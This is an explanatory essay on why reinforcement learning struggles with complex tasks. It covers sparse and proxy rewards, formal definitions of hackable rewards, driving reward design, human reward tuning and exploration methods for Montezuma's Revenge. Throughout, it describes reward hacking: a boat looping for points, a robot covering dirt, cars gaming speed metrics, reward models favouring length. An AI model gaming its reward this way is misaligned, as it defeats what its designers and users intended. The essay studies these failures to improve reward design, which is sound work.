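# Why reinforcement learning alone can struggle on complex tasks, and where human feedback is needed

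## The argument: what a reward tells a learning system and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning is a way of training computer systems by trial and error. The system tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely next time. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models. Unlike supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answer for every training example, reinforcement learning gives the system only a score, so it can discover better actions only by trying them.

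What the system learns then depends heavily on the score. For complex behaviour, the score can be ambiguous in several different ways, and human judgement fixes only some of them. The common argument that this ambiguity requires people to judge the behaviour, and training to follow their judgement, is therefore only partly right.

### How the learning works

At each step the system observes its surroundings, and its *policy*, the rule (usually a neural network) by which it chooses its next action, picks one. The surroundings change. A *reward function*, the rule that gives each action or outcome a number, then produces a reward. This repeats until the attempt ends. The sum of the rewards over the whole attempt is the *return*, and training adjusts the policy to make the return as large as possible on average. Designers often make later rewards count for less, by multiplying in a discount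 factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the twentieth step adds only about 0.14 to the return. The example below uses γ = 1, so its return is the sum of the rewards.

An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so it gets its first rewards by chance. After that, training has to balance repeating actions that earned rewards with *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are still unknown. A policy that stops exploring early tends to stay with the first thing that worked.

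Another difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out which of many earlier actions led to a later reward. A Go program that wins after 150 moves receives a single reward for all of them, though some were probably bad. Learning algorithms handle this by making the moves that appear more often in wins than in losses more likely, which works but takes a lot of games.

### What an "ambiguous" reward can mean

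Sometimes the reward is right but too rare, which is called a *sparse reward*. A reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 for everything else states the goal perfectly, so nobody needs to clarify what "escape" means. But suppose the way out takes 20 turns, each with four choices, and only one sequence works. A random policy will find it about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Until then, every attempt scores 0, which gives no sign of which turns were good.

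Another problem arises when unwanted behaviour can also earn the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes and could simply close its eyes. In another example, a designer notices that a robot which cleans well also uses a lot of bleach, and so rewards it for the amount of bleach it uses. The robot then pours bleach down the drain. Bleach use is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for the goal people have in mind, and it stopped tracking cleaning once the robot was rewarded for it. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose is called *reward hacking*.

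There are also goals that nobody can write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of scrambling an egg and cleaning a table, where it is unclear what function of a robot's sensors would work as a reward. Engineers in this position usually fall back on a proxy, which is why the problem so often leads to reward hacking. The two problems are still distinct, because reward hacking also occurs when designers can define the goal perfectly well. For example, a program may exploit a bug in the code that adds up its score, and the remedy is to fix the bug.

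### A robot and five spots of dirt

Suppose a robot is trained to clean a floor with 5 spots of dirt. It earns 1 for each spot its camera can no longer see and loses 0.1 for every action, to discourage delay. Scrubbing all the dirt away takes 20 actions, for a return of 5 − 2 = 3.0. Dropping a cloth over each spot takes 5 actions, for a return of 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so training favours covering the dirt over removing it.

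The policy will probably learn to cover spots early in training. Covering a spot with the cloth takes one action and earns a net reward of 0.9, while removing one takes four actions in the right order and earns a net 0.6. A policy acting at random will cover a spot long before it scrubs one away, and each success makes it more likely to use the cloth again.

Changing the charge for actions would not make scrubbing the better choice. If the charge is c, scrubbing returns 5 − 20c and covering returns 5 − 5c, so covering returns more whenever c is above zero. At zero both return 5, and the reward doesn't determine which one the robot learns. A fine for using cloths would help until someone fits a camera that tilts. The robot could then point the camera at the ceiling, which takes one action and returns 4.9 at the original charge.

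*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a formal definition of reward hacking that fits this case. In its example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms together at 2, while the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy is hackable because it ranks some pair of outcomes in the opposite order from the true reward. Scrubbing and covering are such a pair. Only the order matters, so a proxy can assign the wrong value to every outcome and do no harm as long as it ranks them as people would.

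### The argument, step by step

Set out in full, the case for human judgement goes like this:

1. Training follows only what the reward distinguishes.
2. For complex behaviour, no written reward ranks outcomes as people do.
3. People can recognise good behaviour that they cannot define.
4. Therefore the reward should come from people's judgement.

Premise 1 would be false if two behaviours earned the same return and training still led reliably to the one people wanted, which can happen. When returns tie, the starting policy determines which behaviour the system learns, and a network that already imitates human writing starts much closer to what people want than a robot moving at random. So the premise describes how reward changes the policy, but it describes the system's final behaviour less well. Reward affects that final behaviour most when training is long and the unwanted behaviour earns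 more reward, as with the cloths.

On a strong reading of premise 2, no suitable reward function exists. This conflicts with the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes this claim and disputes it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single number puts any two outcomes on the same scale, so it cannot represent the preferences of someone who thinks that two outcomes cannot be compared, or that no amount of tidiness makes up for a broken heirloom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what a person's goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it.

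The sceptical side also has a proof. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) showed that some tasks fit no *Markov* reward, meaning one that depends only on the current situation, the action and what comes next, not on earlier steps. In a housework version of one of its small examples, a robot cleans two rooms, using a loud or a quiet machine in each, and its owner accepts any plan except using the loud machine in both. If the three acceptable plans must all earn the same top return, both machines must earn the same reward in each room, so using the loud machine in both also earns the top return. If the acceptable plans only need to earn more than the bad one, a slightly lower reward for the loud machine is enough, because using it twice then earns the least.

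Another way around the problem is to let the reward depend on the whole history of behaviour. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue that if any acceptable history exists, then some reward function makes acceptable behaviour optimal. The strong reading of premise 2 therefore looks too strong for most practical purposes, but the weaker reading, that nobody can write the reward down, is easier to defend. Abel and colleagues mention how awkward it is to put a value on a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor. They also supply algorithms that build a Markov reward whenever one exists, but these require a full statement of which behaviours are acceptable or better than which, and nobody has such a statement for cleaning a table.

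On this weaker reading, premise 2 would be false for a task if a written reward still agreed with people's rankings after long training against it. Many games have such rewards. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues observe in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that rewards are easy to specify for Atari, Go and StarCraft and much harder for household robots and self-driving cars. Yet playing Go well is surely more complex than wiping a table. Premise 2 should therefore cover tasks where no short check can establish whether the task was done well, rather than complex tasks in general. A mathematics problem with a known answer has a short check, and a reward computed from such a check is called a *verifiable reward*.

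Premise 3 fails where people prefer the worse behaviour, or disagree so much that there is no common judgement to follow. Leike and colleagues state a related assumption, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. One exception they give is a hard yes-or-no question, where a person has to work out the answer to tell whether "yes" is right. Asking for an explanation makes evaluation the easier task again, since checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one.

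Human feedback also depends on how much time people have and what they can see. Amodei and colleagues contrast the verdict of a user who has spent a few hours inspecting an office with a signal that is easier to obtain, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing it. A robot that neatly covered the dirt would pass the second check. Someone who judges the robot only from its camera picture repeats the mistake of the written reward. Labellers also get tired or click the same option repeatedly. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers and paid freelancers agreed on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarisation task. The researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on a small subset, so the freelancers were not the only source of disagreement.

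The conclusion, step 4, also assumes that human judgement can be turned into a reward without being distorted, which the premises do not establish. Nobody can score every action through hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so engineers train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate new behaviour, and then train the policy against it. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. But a prediction of what people would approve of is itself a proxy. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), rewards learned from people help avoid the most obvious mistakes but can still lead to reward hacking, even in simple environments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. Step 4 is also less convincing where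 a cheaper alternative to human feedback would work. If a sensor in the floor could detect dirt under a cloth, the cleaning robot might need no human judge.

### Feedback that sets the goal and feedback that helps reach it

Abel and colleagues distinguish reward's role in defining a task from its role in leaving "bread crumbs" that make the task quicker to learn. Human feedback can play either role. Someone who tells the cleaning robot that covering dirt is not cleaning changes its goal, while someone who guides its arm to the sponge helps it learn faster without telling it anything about what people want. A rough test is to ask whether the help would still matter if the system had unlimited attempts. In the maze it would not, given enough exploration. With the dirt it would matter even more, because extra practice would only make the robot better at covering dirt with cloths.

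*Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning towards a goal. A designer may intend these rewards only as help, but they can accidentally change what the system learns to pursue. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces while losing the game.

Human input comes in several forms, and most can serve either purpose. In a *demonstration*, a person shows the behaviour itself, as when a pilot teaches a machine to fly. The person must be able to do the task, using a body or controls similar enough to the machine's. In a *comparison*, a person picks the better of two attempts, and in a *rating*, they give an attempt a score. Comparisons are generally easier because people find it hard to give consistent scores. In a *correction*, a person indicates what the system should have done at a particular point. *Written criteria* describe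 in advance what a good result contains, and a list of them used for grading, often with weights, is a *rubric*.

Examples of finished work can define a goal too. Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a set of lecture slides, describes a robot experiment that began with 50 demonstrations. Copying them succeeded 26% of the time. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise the demonstrations' final states as success and used its output as the reward for reinforcement learning, which raised the success rate to 62%. People's demonstrations gave the robot a goal and a starting point, but it learned much of the skill through practice. The slides warn that the policy may learn to reach situations that were missing from the classifier's training data and that the classifier wrongly accepts as success.

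Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues that all reinforcement learning involves people, because someone has to choose the problem, the available actions and the reward, and someone decides whether the result is fit to use. This is correct, and a useful corrective to talk of machines that learn by themselves. But it is as true of the maze as of the egg, so it cannot show which tasks need people to judge behaviour during training. It is more relevant to checking the result after training. A policy with a high return may be doing something nobody wanted, and Taylor mentions a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. The return will not reveal this, so somebody has to check what the policy actually does.

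## A boat race and simulated driving: rewards that experts wrote by hand

CoastRunners is a computer game in which players race boats around a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets laid out along the course, not for progress around it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by two researchers at the AI company OpenAI, describes what happened when they trained a policy to maximise this score. They had assumed that a policy with a high score would also race fast, and had included the game in an internal set of tests for racing programs.

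The trained boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the course. It still scored 20% higher than human players on average, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

Some invented numbers show why looping wins. Suppose crossing the finish line pays 100 after 100 steps, while the loop pays 10 after every 5 steps, for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two are worth this much at the start:

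Finishing: 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37

Looping: 10 × (0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + …) ≈ 194

Finishing would be the better choice only if the prize for it exceeded about 530. A different discount factor wouldn't help, because by step 100 the looping boat has collected 200 points, most of them earlier than the other boat's 100 points. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best.

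A boat race can be scored without a human judge, because a program can easily detect a boat crossing the finish line. The researchers could have rewarded finishing and ignored the targets, though such a sparse reward can be hard to learn from. OpenAI suggested other remedies, including human demonstrations, and speculated that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. A person was still needed to notice the problem, because the score looked excellent, but anyone watching the boat could see that it wasn't racing.

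### How accurate a proxy has to be

The CoastRunners score was a poor proxy for racing well, which leaves open how good a proxy must be before it is safe to train on. For policies, the definition of a hackable proxy in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* comes down to two inequalities. With J₁ for average return under the true reward and J₂ for average return under the proxy, some pair of policies π and π′ must satisfy

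J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

With π as looping and π′ as racing, the boat game meets this condition.

Some quite crude proxies are unhackable by this test. Suppose that cleaning each of the three rooms in the paper's household robot example is truly worth 1. A proxy that ignores the kitchen and gives a reward of 1 for each of the other two rooms is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher under the proxy is truly worse. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for every room is also unhackable if the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, truly worth 2.5, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

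In these examples the robot follows a fixed plan. Once policies involve chance, a proxy reward can put the outcomes in the right order and still rank the policies wrongly. Suppose a boat can win, finish last or sink, and that these are truly worth 10, 6 and 0. A proxy that scores them 10, 1 and 0 has the order right. A reckless policy that wins half its races and sinks in the other half is truly worth 5, and a cautious one that always finishes last is worth 6, but the proxy scores them 5 and 1. If winning scores 10 and sinking scores 0, finishing last must score exactly 6. With any other score, there are some odds of winning at which the proxy ranks the reckless and cautious policies in the wrong order.

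*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves a general version of this for *stochastic* policies, which choose their actions partly by chance. A policy's average return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. Because returns are linear in these frequencies, two rewards that differ even slightly in their trade-offs will disagree about some pair of policies. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Restricting the set to policies that come close to the best proxy return, or to policies that are nearly free of chance, doesn't avoid the problem.

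Useful unhackable proxies usually do exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by requiring that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. This excludes lists of just two policies, where the original claim could fail: if the true reward ranks one policy above the other, any proxy that also ranks one above the other must either keep that order or reverse it. Narrowing the list can still give a limited guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward.

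*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive, and the original paper acknowledges that it may be. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find them, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. The paper's example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. It would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which is no cause for concern.

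The theorem also gives no reason to prefer human feedback to a written reward, since the paper considers reward models almost certainly hackable too. The paper recommends using reward models to train policies in a controlled setting, then checking the policies before deployment.

### What stronger learners do with a flawed reward

Experiments can test whether training finds the disagreements. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too lightly. Others used a different measure of the same idea, such as average speed instead of average journey time, and one measured traffic speed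 only near where cars merge. The researchers trained policies on each flawed reward, then scored them on the reward they had chosen as the true one. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In the clearest example, cars joined a motorway from a slip road, and the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their car on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then never had to brake, so average speed rose, but average journey time also rose because the stopped car stayed where it was. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this.

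Two of the other failures depend more on whose goals count as the true ones. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward was the expected cost to a patient who can't easily afford treatment. A patient with good insurance might call the same policy an improvement. In the COVID task, larger networks brought in restrictions earlier and kept both infections and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also included the political cost of imposing restrictions before people could see signs of an outbreak. A person has to decide whether to include that political cost in the reward, because training can't settle the question.

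In one of the four harmless cases, the researchers rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so the substitute reward did little harm. Some policies did exploit a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which shows that even a sensible reward depends on the simulator working properly.

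Pan and colleagues found that checking whether the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together isn't a sufficient safeguard. Across a policy's attempts, the two rewards were positively correlated in most of the tasks they examined, including some where larger networks went on to exploit the difference. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far a policy's actions departed from those of a policy that people had already checked. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. The results show that good behaviour from a weak learner is poor evidence that a reward is safe for a stronger one, but they come from small networks in simulators and don't predict how often hacking will occur elsewhere.

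### Writing a better reward for driving

The designers of the boat race should simply have written a better reward, and Pan and colleagues made their rewards flawed on purpose. We can learn more from the rewards that competent researchers write when they are trying to get them right.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and studied the rewards in ten of them closely. Only one of the ten described its learning problem completely, so the reviewers wrote to the researchers for the rest. They proposed eight checks, which come down to these questions:

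1. Does the reward pay for a way of driving rather than for results?
2. Does it rank any two drives in the opposite order from people?
3. Does it accept more risk than people would?
4. Do trained policies show a loophole that the reward encourages?
5. Does it leave out a result that matters?
6. Does it count the same result twice?
7. Did the designers keep adjusting it until the learner did well?
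8. Is the published description incomplete?

Failing any of the first four shows that something is wrong with the reward, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward functions that encouraged particular driving habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

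For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed everyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car the higher return. This mistake is easy to make. If a reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 100 for a crash, a car that crashes after 500 metres ends up with 400 points, while a parked car has none.

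Even a reward that ranks crashing below parking can tolerate far too many crashes. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, a crash earns −20 and staying parked earns 0. If the car crashes with probability q, its average return from driving is

10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q

This is above 0 whenever q is below one third, so training favours driving over parking even if the car crashes on almost one trip in three. For training to favour parking whenever the car crashes more than once in 1,000 trips, the crash penalty would have to be 9,990. Both penalties rank the three outcomes correctly. As with the reckless boat, the problem is how far apart the rewards for those outcomes are.

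Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards and converted the results into kilometres per crash. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would score higher by driving than by staying parked. That estimate is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. The figures show the crash rates at which driving would still outscore parking, not how often the trained cars crashed. The rewards come from research papers rather than from cars on sale, and one was written for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

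Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. With the larger penalty, a beginner that crashes on half its trips would average about −4,990 per trip, so it would learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper level as the driving improves. That seems right, and it separates the reward that defines the goal from the one that helps the car learn, though someone must still decide what the proper level is.

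Asking people to compare finished drives wouldn't show how large the crash penalty should be either, because they will say parking is better than crashing whether the right penalty is 20 or 9,990. To learn how much risk people accept, a designer has to ask them about probabilities or observe their behavior, such as when they decide not to drive in a storm.

When Knox and colleagues tried to write parts of a driving reward themselves, they ran into similar problems. They first measured progress as the share of the route completed. Under that measure, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though the researchers would much rather use the second taxi. Obeying the law was harder to score, because fines, lost time and prison come in different units. Their most promising idea was to convert everything into money,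 using figures that governments already rely on. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million when weighing small reductions in the risk of death. Such a reward would still depend on human judgement, but people would exercise it before training, by setting prices.

### How experts tune their rewards

Eight of the research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a policy, looked at the result and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. They then watched 30 people design rewards by trial and error. The participants came from four American research universities, and most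 were doctoral students who had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour and was paid $40, with a possible $10 bonus for a good result.

The task was a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was for a simulated creature to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty, and on every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and the rewards for four states: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither.

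A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise expresses this goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added something to help the learner. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, the best policy under 25 of the 30 final rewards did the task properly. When they were in opposite corners, this was true of only 14, so 53% of the participants had written a reward that failed to express a goal they fully understood.

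Booth and colleagues traced most of these failures to participants rating how good each condition was on its own. 83% of participants made comments to this effect, while only 30% talked about how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. Although these ratings look reasonable, a hungry creature beside the water gets 0.3 on every step it stays there, and if it leaves to find food it risks a long walk back at −1 per step. The best policy is therefore to stand at the water and drink forever, much as the boat circled its lagoon. Another participant warned aloud against giving any positive reward for hunger without thirst, then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for it.

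A less visible problem with tuning is that a reward that works well after much adjustment may suit one algorithm and its settings rather than the task. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the same game with one simple learning algorithm and ranked them by how well the creature ate. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layout, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is generous in what it counts as overfitting, since participants were tuning for the algorithm they had chosen, not for all three.

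An hour with a toy game can't establish how often professionals make these mistakes. The participants had less time than they would have at work, but their task was also far simpler than driving and came with an exact measure of success. The result also matters for human feedback, because Booth and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts who gave feedback to a learning system also judged each moment on its own. If a designer treats those ratings as rewards and adds them up, training can fail in the same way as it did with the creature that never left the water.

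### Rewards written by language models

Researchers have also used language models to write rewards. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 the code for a simulated robot task and asked it to write candidate reward functions. Their system trained a policy on each candidate, measured how well the policies did the task and passed the results back to GPT-4, which wrote new candidates. The final rewards did better than rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

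Automated reward design is also trial and error, but a computer can test many more rewards than the four or so that each participant tried in Booth and colleagues' study. It can also overfit in the same way. Booth and colleagues observe that automated methods usually choose a reward first and then tune the rest of the learning system, and they suggest searching for both together.

People still have to say what counts as success when reward design is automated. Eureka chose between candidate rewards using a measure of success that people had written for each task. If that measure had been the CoastRunners score, Eureka would have favored rewards that made the boat better at circling the lagoon. Where nobody could write a measure, people could watch the robot and describe what was wrong, and GPT-4 would revise the reward. Knox and colleagues point out that without a known measure of success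 there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward fully, but their checks offer a partial test. Engineers can also apply these checks to a reward written by a language model, for example by comparing the reward it gives for a crash with the reward it gives for staying parked.

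## Montezuma's Revenge: a correct reward that comes too rarely

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, rewards the right behaviour but does so rarely, unlike the boat race and the driving tasks, where rewards came often but favoured the wrong behaviour. The player guides an explorer through a series of chambers, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding enemies and traps. A high score is good evidence of playing well because players can only get one by travelling a long way through the game, but a beginner scores nothing for a very long time.

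The explorer earns the first reward by picking up a key in the opening room, after climbing ladders, using a rope and jumping over a moving skull. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimate that random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps. DQN, the DeepMind program that in 2015 learned to play many Atari games from the screen and the score, got about zero points on this one. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that UCT also scores 0, even though this planning method tries out moves in the simulator before choosing one.

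Bad luck only partly explains the early failures. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that even a random policy leaves the first room once every few million steps, yet DQN and its early successors never learned to do so reliably. Later programs averaged about 2,500 points without any special method of exploration, so learning more from rare successes helped, but they still fell well short of the average human score of 4,753.

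Suppose that a reward requires 50 right choices in a row, and that a random policy has one chance in two of getting each one right. The chance of getting them all right is

(1/2)⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,100,000,000,000,000

or about one in 10¹⁵. A simulator running a million attempts per second would need about 36 years, on average, to produce one success. As in the maze, training has nothing to reinforce until then. Language models run into the same difficulty when every answer they try on a hard problem is wrong.

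Suppose the policy also gets a reward after every ten right choices and keeps what it has learned. Each stretch of ten takes about 1,000 attempts, so the whole sequence takes about 5,000. This reduction in attempts is why designers are tempted to use reward shaping, despite its risks.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

The best-known example of shaping going wrong is a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained it in 1998, rewarded it for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it earned more reward with every circle.

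Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is usually higher for situations that seem closer to the goal. When the system moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

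where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

A two-step route shows why. Let γ be 0.9 and the potentials be 1 at the start, 5 at the halfway point and 0 at the end. (In a task that ends, the final situation must have a potential of 0.) The only ordinary reward is 10 for reaching the end.

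Ordinary return: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Bonus on the first step: 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5

Bonus on the second step: 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5

Return with bonuses: 3.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 8

The bonuses lowered the return by 1, which is the potential of the starting point. They lower the return of every other route from there by the same amount, because each later situation's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the starting point's potential to subtract.

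Suppose the designer mistakenly gives a potential of 8 to a side passage that leads to a prize of only 4. The first step into the passage earns a bonus of 6.2, but the second step subtracts 8, so the passage's return falls from 3.6 to 2.6. The main route is still better by the same margin as before.

A loop gains nothing for the same reason. Without discounting, moving from the start to the halfway point adds 4 and moving back subtracts 4. With γ at 0.9, a policy that goes back and forth forever collects bonuses that total −1, the same as a policy that goes straight to the end, but it never gets the reward of 10. The bicycle's reward and the targets in CoastRunners had no such penalty for moving away from the goal.

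Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the task. Their theorem doesn't guarantee quick learning, though. An agent could spend a long time going into the side passage before it found the better route. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to a coffee machine, which may lead it into a dead end. Useful potentials for Montezuma's Revenge would have to reflect which rooms to visit and which keys to save, so the designer would need to know almost enough to write a guide to the game.

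### Exploring without a human guide

Burda and colleagues instead gave a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random settings and converts each screen into a list of meaningless numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers by training on screens the policy has already visited. Its predictions are poor for screens unlike any it trained on, so the prediction error serves as the bonus. The bonus shrinks as a screen becomes familiar.

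A simpler bonus rewards errors in predicting the next screen, but a policy can earn it indefinitely from anything random, such as a television showing static. Burda and colleagues saw this happen in the game. Their tests sometimes repeated the previous action at random, which made it impossible to predict whether an explorer near a doorway would cross it. A policy they trained with this bonus kept going back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points.

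RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. With the game's score switched off, policies trained on the RND bonus alone still reached more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. The bonus isn't based on potentials, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that adding it preserves the original goal. Once policies had collected the rewards they could get reliably, they often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in training.

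They also seldom finished the first level. It has six doors but only four single-use keys, and the last room is behind two of the doors. The player therefore has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. The score ranks complete games correctly, but here its early rewards lead the player away from the best one.

Ecoffet and colleagues thought exploration was failing because programs lost track of promising places, and because random actions on the way back often stopped them from returning. Their system, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached, treating similar-looking screens as one place. It picks a place, returns there, takes up to 100 random actions and stores anything new. In the example of 50 choices, once the search had stored a place ten choices in, it wouldn't have to get those ten right by luck again.

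The main version of Go-Explore returns to a place by restoring a saved copy of the simulator. The action sequences it finds are fragile, so a second stage uses them like human demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with randomly repeated actions. These policies averaged 43,791 points. When the researchers also had the system track the room, the explorer's position, the level and the keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

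That roughly fortyfold improvement came from human knowledge, even though nobody demonstrated the game or judged an attempt. The method also relies on restoring saved states, which is impossible with a physical robot. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore tested a version that had to play its way back to each place. With similar knowledge of the game, it averaged 97,728 points, so restoring states was a large advantage but not the only reason for the method's success.

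Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. A standard algorithm trained for a billion frames without earning any reward. Go-Explore, again restoring saved states, produced policies that succeeded in 99% of trials.

### Learning from a player who knows the way

Salimans and Chen used a single human demonstration to supply starting points for practice. The policy first started near the end of the demonstration, where it needed only a few right actions to reach the next reward. As it improved, they moved the starting point back. In the example of 50 choices, moving it back one choice at a time would leave only one unknown choice at each stage, so learning the whole sequence would take about 100 attempts instead of 10¹⁵. The method reached each starting point by restoring the simulator, as Go-Explore does, and the policy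 still learned from the game's own score.

Burda and colleagues report that several methods using demonstrations matched or beat human experts at the game. They add that these methods benefited from a version in which the same actions always had the same results, so a policy could succeed partly by memorising a sequence of actions.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) made the task harder by hiding the game's score from the system, which then had to learn the goal as well as how to reach it. An expert game tester recorded five games, averaging 33,220 points. The system first learned to imitate these games, then practised using rewards from a model that the researchers had trained on comparisons between 1.7-second clips of play. In most runs, a program compared the clips using the hidden score, which let the researchers separate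 the value of comparisons from the effects of human error.

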